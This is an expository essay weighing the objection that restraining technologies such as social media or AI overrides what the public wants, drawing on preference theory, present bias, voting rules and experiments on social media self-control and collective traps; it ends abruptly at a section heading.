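# Does restricting a technology override what the public wants?

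## The objection and the terms needed to judge it

Restraining a technology means deciding to slow, limit, suspend or ban its development or use when it could otherwise go ahead. Legislatures have restrained alcohol sales and tobacco smoking, and voters in some countries have rejected nuclear power. In the 1970s, molecular biologists suspended some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different organisms. Campaigners now ask governments to restrain artificial intelligence.

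One objection to restraint is that it puts the judgement of a few people in place of the will of the many who use the technology or would gain from it. Unlike the practical objections that rivals will go ahead anyway or that the benefits forgone will exceed the harm avoided, this one can be made even by someone who grants that restraint might work and might be wise. The usual reply is that what people choose in the moment can differ from what they want on reflection. A smoker who buys a packet on Tuesday may have resolved on Monday to quit, so whoever takes the packet away may be carrying out the smoker's own wish. Both sides appeal to what people want, but that phrase has several meanings, which can support opposite conclusions.

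### Three versions of the objection

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, stated the objection plainly in April 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how to keep people's relationships with AI companions healthy. Zuckerberg answered that people use what is valuable to them, and that deciding in advance that some use is bad often cuts off value. In his experience, when you think someone's habit is bad and they think it is valuable, most of the time "they're right and you're wrong", and you have yet to work out why. Patel called himself fairly libertarian on the matter, but he was not sure that TikTok users would say they were happy with the time they spend on the app.

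Call this the argument from use. People use the technology, so they want it, so restraint takes from them something they want. Some of its defenders go further and treat use as consent to what the companies are doing. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. People could have declined the technology at a cost they could reasonably bear.
2. They knew roughly what they would get from it and what they would give up.
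3. What they chose at the moment of choosing is what they want overall.
4. Wanting to use the product amounts to wanting the thing that restraint would stop.

In his answer, Zuckerberg defends the middle two by saying that people are smart and know what is valuable in their lives. Critics of the argument tend to dispute the outer two as well. A reporter may keep an account on a platform she dislikes because her job expects it of her. A parent who asks a chatbot for a shopping list has shown a liking for help with shopping lists, but not a wish for companies to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to match or outdo people at most mental work. As for knowledge, consent in medicine means informed consent, and few users of any product know much about how its makers run it or how it harms other people.

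The argument from substituted judgement is about who decides. Suppose a ministry suspends a technology on the advice of a panel of specialists, and nobody asks the public. One can object to this without holding any view on whether users know their own interests. But the objection rests on four assumptions. The first is that the public holds, or could form, an opinion that differs from the panel's. The second is that the public has not handed over the decision, either directly or through the people it elected. The third is that the question depends at least partly on values, since hardly anyone objects to engineers deciding how thick a reactor wall should be. The fourth is that stopping a technology requires a public mandate but starting one does not, since founders and investors rarely ask the public either.

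*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, describes a situation that closely fits the objection. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the immediate drawbacks of restraint become more noticeable. People may also grow attached to AI companions or come to expect medical breakthroughs, and governments may then face popular opposition. The paper holds that the risks of continuing would probably outweigh the immediate drawbacks of restraint. If a government acted on this view after the public had weighed the same drawbacks and reached the opposite conclusion, it would be overriding what the public wants. Public opinion could also turn against AI because of lost jobs or criminal misuse, in which case the objection would not apply.

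A third argument, from tomorrow's majority, is that even if most people today want the restraint, it may override what a later majority wants. The argument has three premises. The first is that restraints can outlast the majorities that adopt them. A legislature may entrench a rule, which means making it harder to repeal than an ordinary law. Leaving a treaty may damage relations with other states, and an industry that closes loses its engineers, so a later vote to resume may achieve little. The second premise is that later majorities may well disagree, because they know more or simply because they are different people. The third is that going ahead leaves those people freer than holding back. *The Closing Window* gives a reason to doubt the third premise in the case of AI. If growing dependence makes restraint harder each year, a majority that lets development continue also narrows its successors'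 choices.

The three arguments can apply separately. If a large elected majority bans a popular product and a simple vote can repeal the ban, the argument from use applies but the other two largely don't. Only the argument from substituted judgement applies when scientists impose a short moratorium on themselves, covering a technique nobody uses yet.

All three are close to a charge of paternalism, which means restricting people's choices for their own good without their consent. Much restraint is not paternalistic. A restaurant smoking ban meant to protect waiters restricts smokers for someone else's good, and the neighbours of a nuclear plant who vote to close it are protecting themselves. When a restriction does aim at the good of the people it restricts, the reply about the smoker is that he consents, or would consent, so the restriction is not paternalistic. The difficulty is with "would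 consent". Unlike a smoker who signs up for a clinic, one who would agree if he knew more and thought harder has not yet agreed, and someone else is predicting that he would.

### What people choose, what they say, and what they would want on reflection

A revealed preference is what an observer infers that a person wants from their choice among the options they had. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi explains that his profession likes the idea because anyone can watch a choice, whereas happiness has to be found by introspection. He adds that this works only if people's choices show what they really want, which he thinks is not always so. A choice also reveals a preference only among the options the person had. A teenager who joins a platform where all her friends already are has shown that she prefers being on it with them to being off it alone,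 but not whether she would prefer that none of them were on it.

A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, for instance in a poll. It can cover options that no shop sells, including that a product should not exist. But people give up nothing by answering, and their answers can depend on how the question is worded.

A considered preference is what a person wants after getting relevant information, reflecting, and setting aside passing temptation or alarm. The reply about the smoker relies on this idea, and philosophers have defined it in ways that lead to different verdicts.

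Harsanyi's version starts by distinguishing actual preferences from informed ones. Actual preferences are those a person's choices and words indicate, so on his account a poll answer can be as mistaken as a purchase. Informed preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant information and full use of it. His example is a man with pneumonia who asks for one medicine because he falsely believes it will cure him, when a different one would. The man actually prefers the medicine he asks for, but his informed preference is for the one that works. In earlier writing, Harsanyi called the two kinds "manifest" and "true" preferences, and he defined true preferences more strictly, as those a person would have with the facts, the most careful reasoning and a frame of mind suited to choosing well.

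Harsanyi treats drug addiction as the test case. An addict has strong reasons to stop, since the drug threatens his health, work and family, and strong reasons to go on, since he enjoys the euphoria and dreads withdrawal. Suppose he reflects carefully and decides that he would be better off without the drug, but gives in each time the urge comes. If he seems serious about quitting, for instance because he is willing to seek medical help, Harsanyi takes quitting to be what he really prefers. If the addict instead reflects just as carefully and decides to carry on, Harsanyi accepts that carrying on is in his interest. In both cases Harsanyi relies on the addict's own judgement, which no doctor or official may overrule by pointing to the harm.

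Harsanyi also excludes spurious preferences, which he argues are not real preferences at all, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands dozens of times a day or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. A drawback of his account is that informed preferences are, as he describes them, theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. Anyone who wants to base a policy on them has to estimate them, so the argument from substituted judgement can be raised again.

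In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the moral philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a different test, which he applied to desires, above all desires for things wanted for their own sake. *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, by James Sennett, describes the test as a procedure in which the person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy", though it includes much less than real therapy does. Nobody may influence the person through prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or induced relaxation, because each of these could introduce somebody else's values. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational otherwise.

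That last step has an odd result, which Brandt accepted. Some desires took hold so early and so firmly that no amount of information will change them, and his definition counts them as rational. Sennett applies this to a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger, and to an alcoholic who still drinks after losing his family, his job and his friends. Their cravings count as rational if they persist despite knowledge of the facts. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake and suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that information cannot change.

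The two accounts agree about the man with pneumonia and differ about the drinker. Harsanyi asks what the drinker would decide on reflection, and a serious decision to quit outranks the craving. Brandt asks whether each desire can withstand the facts. Both the craving and the wish to quit may survive this test, and the test alone does not rank them. Loeb (1995) groups Brandt's account with other "full-information" theories of a person's good, including the philosopher Peter Railton's, which handles the drinker more easily. On Railton's view, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation fully informed and free of errors in reasoning. An informed drinker can feel the craving and still want his actual self not to act on it.

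The feature of Brandt's test that Sennett likes least is an advantage in disputes about restraint. The test considers only how a person does or would respond to the facts, and sets no standard for how he ought to respond. An official who cites the test to override a desire would therefore have to show that information eliminates the desire, which is an empirical claim that can be refuted. Harsanyi's account lets supporters of restraint discount a craving that persists despite the information, but it requires evidence of a reflective decision that the person may never have put into words.

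### How a plan can reverse overnight

The smoker's trouble need not come from ignorance. Economists describe a common form of it as present bias, which means giving extra weight to what happens now, so that a person's plan for tomorrow is reversed when tomorrow comes. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, trace the standard formula to work of the 1960s and its popularity to David Laibson's doctoral dissertation of 1994. In one common notation, the value today of a stream of experiences is

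U = u(0) + β[δu(1) + δ²u(2) + ...]

where u(0) is the satisfaction a person gets today, u(1) tomorrow's, and so on. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which shrinks satisfaction a little more with each day of delay. The factor β multiplies everything that is not today, once, whatever its distance. When β equals 1 there is no present bias, and the further it falls below 1 the more the present dominates.

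Suppose an evening on an app gives a person 10 units of satisfaction that night and takes away 15 the next day, through lost sleep and unfinished work. Let β be 0.6 and δ be 1. When the evening comes, the benefit counts in full and the loss counts at six-tenths, so the app is worth 10 − 9 = 1, and the person uses it. The day before, the benefit and the loss both lie in the future, so β shrinks both. The app is then worth 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3, and the person plans to stay off it. The person learns nothing new between making the plan and abandoning it.

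Impatience alone would not produce this reversal. Suppose the person had no present bias but discounted heavily each day, with β at 1 and δ at 0.6. In the evening the app is again worth 10 − 9 = 1. The day before, it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.36 × 15 = 0.6, which is still positive, so the person plans to use the app and then does.

The example also shows why the definition of a considered preference has to mention temptation as well as information. The person already knows about the 15 units, so a warning label would not change the sum, but choosing at a different time would.

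An observer also can't tell from use alone which kind of user he is looking at. With a cost of 15 and β at 0.6, anyone who gets more than 9 from the evening will open the app. Those who get between 9 and 15 had planned the day before not to open it, while those who get more than 15 had planned to. The two groups look identical in a company's usage figures. To separate them, a researcher needs to see more than one kind of choice. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe comparing decisions that trade satisfaction now against satisfaction later with decisions in which both lie in the future.

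The formula doesn't determine which of the two judgements should count as the person's own. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that economists have no agreed criterion. They favour the long-run view, which sets β to 1 and so counts the evening on the app as a loss of 5. An older approach calls an outcome better only if the person would be no worse off from the standpoint of any day. The two criteria disagree about a single evening, because using the app is worth 1 to the person at the time. They agree when the example covers two evenings. Seen from the first evening, that evening's use is worth 1 and the next evening's is worth −3, a total of −2, so even with the app in hand the person would rather have neither evening than both. On the second day, when the harm from the first evening is felt and another evening of use lies ahead, the person would also prefer that neither had happened. O'Donoghue and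 Rabin report that the two criteria often agree in this way, and they expect the long-run view to prevail.

A person in that position has a reason to precommit, which means removing or penalising some of their own future options so that they keep to their present plan. Whether a whole society can precommit is a harder question, for which Prohibition and smoking bans are test cases. Much depends on whether people foresee the reversal. Researchers call people who foresee it "sophisticated" and people who don't "naive", though many are somewhere in between. Foreseeing the reversal does not always help. *Doing It Now or Later* (Rabin and O'Donoghue, 1999) models an activity that a person must do exactly once. It finds that when the reward is immediate, naive people act too soon and sophisticated people act even sooner, because someone who expects to give in later has less reason to hold out now.

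O'Donoghue and Rabin, who did much to develop the theory of present bias, warn against using it to explain every regrettable habit. They think differences in how much people smoke are far more likely to come from differences in taste, price and peer pressure in youth than from differences in present bias. People also form habits and mispredict their future tastes. Even a purchase that looks like precommitment, such as a small packet of snacks bought at a higher price per gram, may come from a buyer who wrongly expects not to want more. Anyone who defends a restriction by saying that users are acting against their own plans has to show that users had such plans.

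### From one person to a public

Even if every citizen has formed a considered preference, a government still has to combine those preferences. A collective preference is what a group wants under a specified set of options and a specified rule for combining its members' views. Changing the options or the rule can change the collective preference.

Imagine an electorate choosing among stopping a technology, slowing it, and letting it run at full speed.

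| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Stop | Slow | Full speed |
| 28% | Slow | Stop | Full speed |
| 42% | Full speed | Slow | Stop |

If each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins, full speed wins with 42%. But slowing beats full speed by 58 to 42 in a head-to-head vote, because those who would rather stop prefer slowing to full speed. Slowing also beats stopping, by 70 to 30, so it is the only option that defeats each of the others head to head, even though it has the fewest first choices. Under a third common rule, a run-off between the two options with the most first choices, stopping beats full speed by 58 to 42, because those who wanted to slow the technology vote for stopping. The three rules produce three different winners from the same preferences.

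Questions with two options have the same problem, though it is harder to see. In this electorate, 58% would choose a ban over full speed, but 70% would choose a slowdown over a ban. One newspaper could report that the public wants a ban and another that the public rejects one, and both would have their figures right. Rankings also leave out how much people care. If full speed meant a cure for many of the 42% and only mild unease for everyone else, a rule that added up strengths of preference, as a utilitarian like Harsanyi would want, might still put full speed first.

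Survey designers have ways to reduce this problem. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of attitudes to AI, asked respondents to rate a series of statements from 1 to 7, some about slowing AI development and others about banning its most advanced forms. The researchers averaged the ratings into one score for slowing and another for banning. This design lets respondents show that they would accept either policy, which a forced choice would prevent. But two high scores don't show which policy a respondent would choose if only one were on offer, and the result in the invented electorate depends on that choice.

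## An experiment on self-control and social media use

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, describe an experiment they ran in the United States in the spring and summer of 2020. They recorded what people chose for themselves in advance and what they did when the time came, and concluded that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. If that is right, then for nearly a third of the time people spend on these apps, what they choose in the moment is not what they want overall, contrary to the argument from use. But only about half of the 31 percent comes directly from what the participants did, and the rest comes from a model of how habits build up.

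### What the participants did

The three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not reveal the study's subject. Each participant had an Android phone and installed Phone Dashboard, an app that logged what was on the screen. The study focused on six apps or kinds of app that participants found especially tempting: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Its figures for "social media" cover all six. At the start, the 1,933 people in the final analysis spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps. In the first survey, 42 percent said their overall phone use was about right, and nearly all the others said it was too much.

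A randomly chosen quarter of the participants were offered $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This works out to $2.50 for every hour they stayed off the apps. During those weeks, they used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than participants without the offer, a 39 percent reduction. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the offer ended and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. The lasting reduction is evidence of habit, since using the apps less at one time seems to have made people want them less later.

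Separately, the researchers gave a random 60 percent of participants a tool for limiting their own future use. They could set a daily limit for any app on their phone, and changes took effect the next day. When they reached the limit, the app closed. Some people could then extend their time immediately, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and the rest could not extend it that day. The researchers offered no reward for setting limits, but they used the surveys to walk people through the process and encourage them to choose limits that matched the use they had called ideal.

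Among people given the tool, use of the six apps fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. It was still 19 minutes lower in the final week, six weeks after the last survey. About 89 percent of the group set a binding limit at some point, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks. People who could stop when they meant to would have little reason to pay for it.

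The 89 percent is less striking than it looks. A limit counted as binding if it would have shortened someone's use of an app on even one day before the treatment began, so a generous cap could qualify. And if 42 percent of this group called their phone use about right, as in the whole sample, at least 31 percent both said so and set a binding limit, because 89 and 42 add up to 131. That isn't necessarily a contradiction, since a person can want less Facebook and more podcasts, as the average participant did. But some may have set limits mainly because a survey led them to. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the tool without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. Only about 5 percent of the people who took their first survey already used an app to limit their phone use.

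The limits people set would have removed 53 minutes a day across all apps, but the actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because people extended their limits. Roughly half of the time the tool cut from the six apps went to other apps on the same phone.

The researchers also asked participants to predict their own use, reminded them beforehand how much they had been using the apps, and paid them for accuracy. People with neither the bonus nor the tool still underestimated their use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. Participants predicted the effects of habit better, foreseeing that the bonus would keep reducing their use after it ended. But those who knew the bonus was coming seem not to have acted on this understanding. They hardly cut back beforehand, even though starting early would have made the paid weeks easier.

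### From 22 minutes to 31 percent

In the model, a person values an hour on the apps more when the hour arrives than when planning ahead. The difference, in dollars per hour, is called temptation. It makes people's actions diverge from their plans, much as the factor β does in the formula for present bias. Each person also has a stock of habit, which grows with use, fades with time, and makes further use more attractive.

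The bonus shows how strongly people respond to price. At $2.50 an hour, it cut daily use by 55.9 minutes. If demand is linear, each dollar per hour cuts daily use by 55.9 / 2.5 = 22.4 minutes.

The effect of the limits can be used to estimate how much temptation increases use. In the first three weeks with the tool, use fell by 24.3 minutes a day. The main version of the model assumes that the tool removed temptation entirely and did nothing else, which implies that temptation had been adding 24.3 minutes a day. A price cut of 24.3 / 22.4, or about $1.09 an hour, would add the same amount. Under that assumption, a tax of $1.09 an hour would reduce people's use to the level they would choose in advance.

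The aftermath of the bonus shows how much habit adds to this. From the way the effect faded, from 55.9 minutes to 19.2 and then 12.3, the researchers estimate that from one three-week period to the next

new stock = 0.299 × (old stock + use)

and that each minute in the stock adds 1.15 minutes to daily use. For someone whose use is steady, the stock settles at 0.299 / (1 − 0.299) = 0.43 of that use. Each minute of steady use therefore keeps up 0.43 × 1.15 = 0.49 of a minute more through habit.

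Now suppose temptation disappears for good. Use drops by 24.3 minutes directly, and the weaker habit lowers it further, by 0.49 of the total drop. If D is that total,

D = 24.3 + 0.49 × D

which gives D = 24.3 / 0.51, or about 48 minutes. That is 31 percent of the 153 minutes people used at the start.

Partial unawareness adds almost nothing to this figure, because in the main version of the model people give in to temptation to the same extent whether or not they predicted it. Participants' guesses were 6.1 minutes too low. At 22.4 minutes per dollar, they overlooked about $0.27 of the $1.09, or a quarter of their temptation. Unawareness has more effect on what they do beforehand, because someone who underestimates their temptation will want fewer or looser limits.

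The weakest part of the calculation is the contribution of habit. Half of the 31 percent depends on use falling further as people's habits fade, and this further decline did not show up in the experiment. If the model were right, the numbers above imply that the effect of the limits should have grown from 24 minutes to about 41 by the last three weeks. Instead it shrank, and was 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues note this tension and suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the tool, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

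Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. People kept extending their limits, so the tool probably didn't remove all temptation, and the estimate misses whatever remained. Alternative methods, including one based on what people would pay for the tool, put temptation between about $1 and $3 an hour. The participants were volunteers who were younger, better educated and more often female than American adults overall, and weighting the results to correct for this raises the estimate. The model also leaves out the effect of one person's use on another's. The data come from the first months of the pandemic, when 88 percent of participants said they were using their phones more because of it.

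In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that short-video feeds have spread widely since then. They also stress how much people differ. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants (the earlier paper gives 26 percent) and for more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The experiment established that a voluntary tool, with some guidance, cut use by about a sixth for at least three months. A cut of a third is a reasonable guess at the long-run effect of removing temptation altogether, but the experiment did not establish it.

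Even if the figure is right, people may be much better off with the apps than without them. The brief puts the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. It also cites estimates of users' gains from individual platforms, which range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

### Whose judgement counts

Calling the 48 minutes "overuse" gives priority to the limit a person set the day before over the same person's wish for more time that evening. Neither the experiment nor the formula for present bias shows which preference is right.

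The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a standard for such cases in *Nudge* (2008). They recommend nudges that aim to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". A nudge steers people by changing how their options are presented, without taking any away. Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) explains how the standard applies to people who know they have a self-control problem. It describes such a person as both a planner with long-term aims and a doer who faces the temptation. In one example, a smoker who has been unable to quit cannot bear the graphic pictures on a new packet, so he quits and is glad. He wanted to quit beforehand and approves afterwards, so he is better off by his own judgement.

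Many of the experiment's users fit this description. They said they wanted to use their phones less, and they set limits and kept those limits for months. People with the tool also came to rate their phones' effect on their lives more favourably than people without it, which is some evidence that they approved afterwards.

The standard gives less guidance when the nudge itself produces the judgement. Sunstein imagines a woman whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan. She likes it, but she would have liked an expensive plan just as much if she had started in that one. She is better off by her own judgement in both cases, and Sunstein accepts that somebody has to ask directly which plan is better for her. Participants may be in the same position if they had never thought about how long to spend on Instagram until a survey asked for the ideal amount.

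In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), the economist Robert Sugden says he thinks the phrase is used for two different ideas. He accepts it for people who admit that they are acting against their own better judgement. But he argues that Thaler and Sunstein often use it to mean what a person would choose with full information, full attention and complete self-control. This second use assumes that each of us has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that our psychology stops it from acting on them. Sugden sees no evidence for such an agent. Even if the customers of a cafeteria made no errors, the order of the dishes may still affect what they pick. The same doubt applies to Harsanyi's informed preferences, because a person with more information may still not reach one settled answer.

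Sugden also suspects that few people see themselves as weak-willed. He imagines asking Jane, who is overweight and knows what dieticians advise, why she takes cake instead of fruit. She might say that she resolves not to and then can't resist. But she might equally say that the advice keeps changing, that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her, or that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about resolutions. She admits a mistake only in the first answer. Similarly, a user who extends her Instagram limit may have given in to temptation, or she may have decided that a friend's bad news was worth another half hour. The main estimate at least doesn't count such extensions as failures, because it uses only the reduction in use that remained after people had extended their limits.

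Sunstein answered the claim about weak will with a survey of about 200 people, 70 percent of whom agreed that they had some issue of self-control. In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) replies that this is very easy to agree with, because it covers any issue, however small. He suggests looking at how many people use tools to restrain themselves, such as a button that locks gamblers out of their own accounts. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, users locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one for every 900 users.

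The experiment is a test of this kind, and take-up was far higher. The figure was lower on a stricter measure, which had participants weigh the bonus against a fixed payment. On that measure, 24 percent said they wanted an incentive to use their phones less even if it might earn them less money. So at least in this sample, people who knowingly want help against themselves are not rare, though they may be far fewer than the 78 percent who kept their limits. These results don't show that a consistent inner self lies beneath participants' choices.

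In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2008) try to define a person's welfare by choices alone. Roughly, one option is better for someone than another if they never choose the other when both are available. Suppose a user picks 30 minutes of Instagram over 60 when she plans her evening the day before, but picks 60 over 30 when the evening comes. She has chosen each over the other, so the rule ranks neither above the other. An economist could discard the evening choice because temptation distorted it, or the earlier one because people undervalue the pleasure when they plan ahead. Bernheim and Rangel hold that the choices alone can't show which one to discard, and that anyone who discards a choice needs a separate reason, for instance that something confused or manipulated the chooser.

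Under their rule, if the user never picks zero minutes, either the day before or in the evening, then both 30 and 60 minutes are better for her than none. A ban therefore makes her worse off, at least as long as everyone else stays on the app. The participants' own limits also count against a ban, since they would have removed only 53 of the 333 minutes a day that people spent on their phones.

Glen Whitman and Mario Rizzo (2015) argue in *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism* that even if inconsistent preferences were irrational, this would not justify an official in picking one as the true preference. In *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking*, Rizzo and Whitman (2019) list things such an official would need to know but usually doesn't, including how large people's biases are, what people already do about them, how they would get around a rule, and how they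 differ from one another.

The experiment provides only some of this knowledge. Its estimates of temptation differ threefold depending on the method, and participants spent much of the time they saved on other apps. Suppose a regulator capped everyone at 105 minutes a day, the model's estimate of average use without temptation. The cap would restrict heavy users who had planned every minute, but it would not help a light user who meant to spend 20 minutes and spent 60.

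### Limits people set and limits others set

With a voluntary limit, no regulator has to work out what each person planned. The 42 percent who think their phone use is about right can ignore the tool, and the others can decide which apps to restrict and by how much. The tool also mostly helped the people who wanted it. Its benefits, as measured by the surveys, were two to three times larger for participants who started with more interest in cutting back, or with more signs of addiction, than for the rest.

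A voluntary limit also doesn't depend on a consistent inner self. It requires only that a person decided to set it, and she can change it for the next day. While the limit is in force, it favours her earlier choice over her later one, but a short delay softens this. If she has to wait two minutes for more time, she is deciding about the near future rather than this instant. If the urge fades quickly, she decides in a frame of mind similar to the one in which she set the limit, and if she has a good reason to go on, she loses only two minutes.

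A ban takes away the 105 minutes of use that people would have chosen in advance, as well as the 48 minutes they wouldn't have. Harm to others, or what users want as a group, might still justify it. But it can't be defended as carrying out these participants' own plans, because hardly any of the evidence suggests that they planned to give up the apps.

However, voluntary limits do nothing for people who don't see a problem. Sugden describes a man who eats a fatty diet for years, believing it is sensible. A tool can't help him keep a resolution he hasn't made, and the same is true of a user who has no idea how long she spends scrolling. Teaching people how feeds hold their attention might help some of them, as Allcott and colleagues suggest, but users would still decide for themselves whether to act.

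The study included nobody under 18. According to the brief, adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, so they may have little interest in limiting their use. When a parent or a legislature decides for them, it is harder to argue that the decision carries out their own wishes than it is for adults, so the argument has to rest more on protecting them.

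Limits that are easy to override also achieve less. Most of the tools built into phones let people extend their time immediately, and few people use them. The brief proposes that governments could require better tools, regular prompts to set a limit, or even default limits that users can change. Defaults raise the same problem as the health plan, because if people keep whatever limit their phone came with, that doesn't show it was the right one. In 2019 the American senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have set the default for social media at 30 minutes a day. That is far below the 105 minutes in the model, even allowing for the browsers and videos included in that figure.

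Legislators can also restrict particular features and leave the apps available. A New York law bars platforms from showing algorithmic feeds to under-18s without a parent's consent, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in how they designed their platforms. Allcott and colleagues suggest distinguishing an addictive feature from a merely engaging one by asking whether users would choose in advance to do without it. The standard is then still the user's own judgement, but researchers have yet to answer the question for most features.

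Finally, a limit applies only to the phone of the person who sets it, so it doesn't reduce the pressure to use the same social media as their friends.

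## Social media users who would prefer the platforms gone, and Australia's ban for under-16s

A product market trap is a product that many people use only because their friends do, although they would prefer that it did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested whether TikTok and Instagram are such traps in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The average user in their sample would have needed to be paid to leave a platform on their own, but would have paid for everyone on campus to leave together. If that is right, even people with perfect self-control may use a platform without being glad that it exists, and a rule for everybody could get them all to leave together, which none of them can arrange alone.

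### Three prices for leaving

The four economists ran a survey about TikTok in July 2023. In August and September they ran another about Instagram and, for comparison, navigation apps such as Google Maps. Their main results come from 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and 272 users of the navigation apps, all of whom had agreed to consider deactivating their accounts for four weeks.

To make the answers count, the researchers said they would pick one student at random from each university, and a computer would draw an offer of money for that student to deactivate. If the offer was higher than the lowest amount she had said she would accept, she would get the full offer. Otherwise there would be no deal. Under these rules, a student does best by telling the truth. If $50 is really enough for her, claiming to need $100 could make her miss an $80 offer she would have liked, and claiming to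 need only $20 could mean she has to leave for $30. The survey used a series of choices between two options to narrow her lowest amount to a $20 range.

The researchers first asked users how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, and about nine in ten users wanted some payment. Economists usually measure a product's worth to its users this way, and by this measure both platforms benefit their users a lot.

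The researchers then described to the students a larger study that they would run if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. In one version, they would offer every participating student there money to deactivate, and they expected 90 percent to comply. Under those conditions, users would deactivate TikTok for only $39 and Instagram for $37, since a platform is worth less when fewer friends are on it.

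In the other version, one student would decide whether all the participants, including her, left the platform. The researchers would pay each of the others just enough to compensate them for leaving. When the student deciding was offered no money, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users chose to have everyone leave. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 for everyone to leave, and Instagram users would pay $6.

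| Average value for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users | Maps users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Need $55 | Need $47 | Need $49 |
| Leaving when others are asked to leave too | Need $39 | Need $37 | Need $41 |
| Everyone on campus leaving | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 | Need $17 |

The Instagram figure in the last row is uncertain because answers varied widely. Its standard error is about $7, so the true average could easily be zero or above. The median Instagram user would have had to be paid about $10 to accept a shutdown. The TikTok result is firmer, since its standard error is about $5 and the median user would have paid about $10 for a shutdown.

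People who did not use each platform also said how much they would pay for the users on campus to leave it. The average was $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, though only 25 people answered for Instagram. A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports averages of $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram across users and nonusers together. Those averages depend on the share of nonusers in the sample, which was nearly half for TikTok.

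Navigation apps are a useful comparison because few people feel left out when their friends use a map. The average user would have needed $17 to accept losing them along with everyone else, so the method doesn't make every product look unwanted. But even navigation apps were worth $32 less to users when everyone would lose them than when only the user would. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest this may be because some people dislike large technology companies or seeing others on their phones. The format of the questions may also have contributed, because only the last one let people put a negative price on the product.

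For Instagram the fall was $53, a statistically significant $21 more than for Maps. This is good evidence that other people's use puts pressure on students, but it is less certain that the pressure leaves the average user worse off. If the format alone caused the $32 fall for Maps and had the same effect on the other apps, the corrected averages would be positive, about $8 for TikTok and $26 for Instagram.

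### Why people use what they wish did not exist

Take a student with the average TikTok values, and count her wellbeing as zero if nobody on campus uses the app. When everyone uses it, including her, she is at −24. She would need $55 to leave alone, so being the only one without it would put her at

−24 − 55 = −79

As long as the others stay, she is better off staying (−24) than leaving (−79). If she could decide for everyone, she would have them all leave, herself included, which would put her at zero. This can be true even if she knows all the facts and sticks to every plan she makes.

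This is a different problem from weak self-control. Limits that people set on their own phones may well reduce the 31 percent of use that Allcott and colleagues attribute to self-control problems, but a limit that kept this student off TikTok would be a loss to her that she values at $55. She needs the others to leave as well, and she can't make that happen by limiting her own use. The first premise of the argument from use, that she could have declined the product at a reasonable cost, is therefore false in her case. Bernheim and Rangel's rule counts a ban as a loss to users if everyone else stays on the app, but that condition doesn't hold when the ban covers everyone.

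A joint decision would also need some way to hold people to it. TikTok users still wanted $39 to leave even when the researchers were asking the others to leave too. If students left by agreement, many would be tempted to return, and each one who did would add to the pressure on the rest. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody did. An agreement to drive on the left doesn't have this problem, because nobody gains by driving on the right once everyone else is on the left.

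Fear of missing out and addiction can both keep the same person on a platform. The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without their platform why they still used it. Among Instagram users, 76 percent mentioned a fear of missing out and 11 percent mentioned addiction. Among TikTok users, the figures were 40 and 33 percent. When asked how they would feel if only they left, about a third of these users on each platform said they would be indifferent, and more than a sixth expected to benefit. Users who gave either of those answers don't seem to stay because their friends do, so habit or temptation may better explain why they stay.

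In another question, 33 percent of TikTok users said their favourite outcome would be to deactivate their own accounts while everyone else stayed, which they could have done at any time for free. Yet when the choice involved money, only 8 percent were willing to be the only one to leave without being paid. Some of the 33 percent may lack the self-control to do what they want, and others may have answered carelessly because nothing was at stake.

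### A shutdown for a month or a world without the platform

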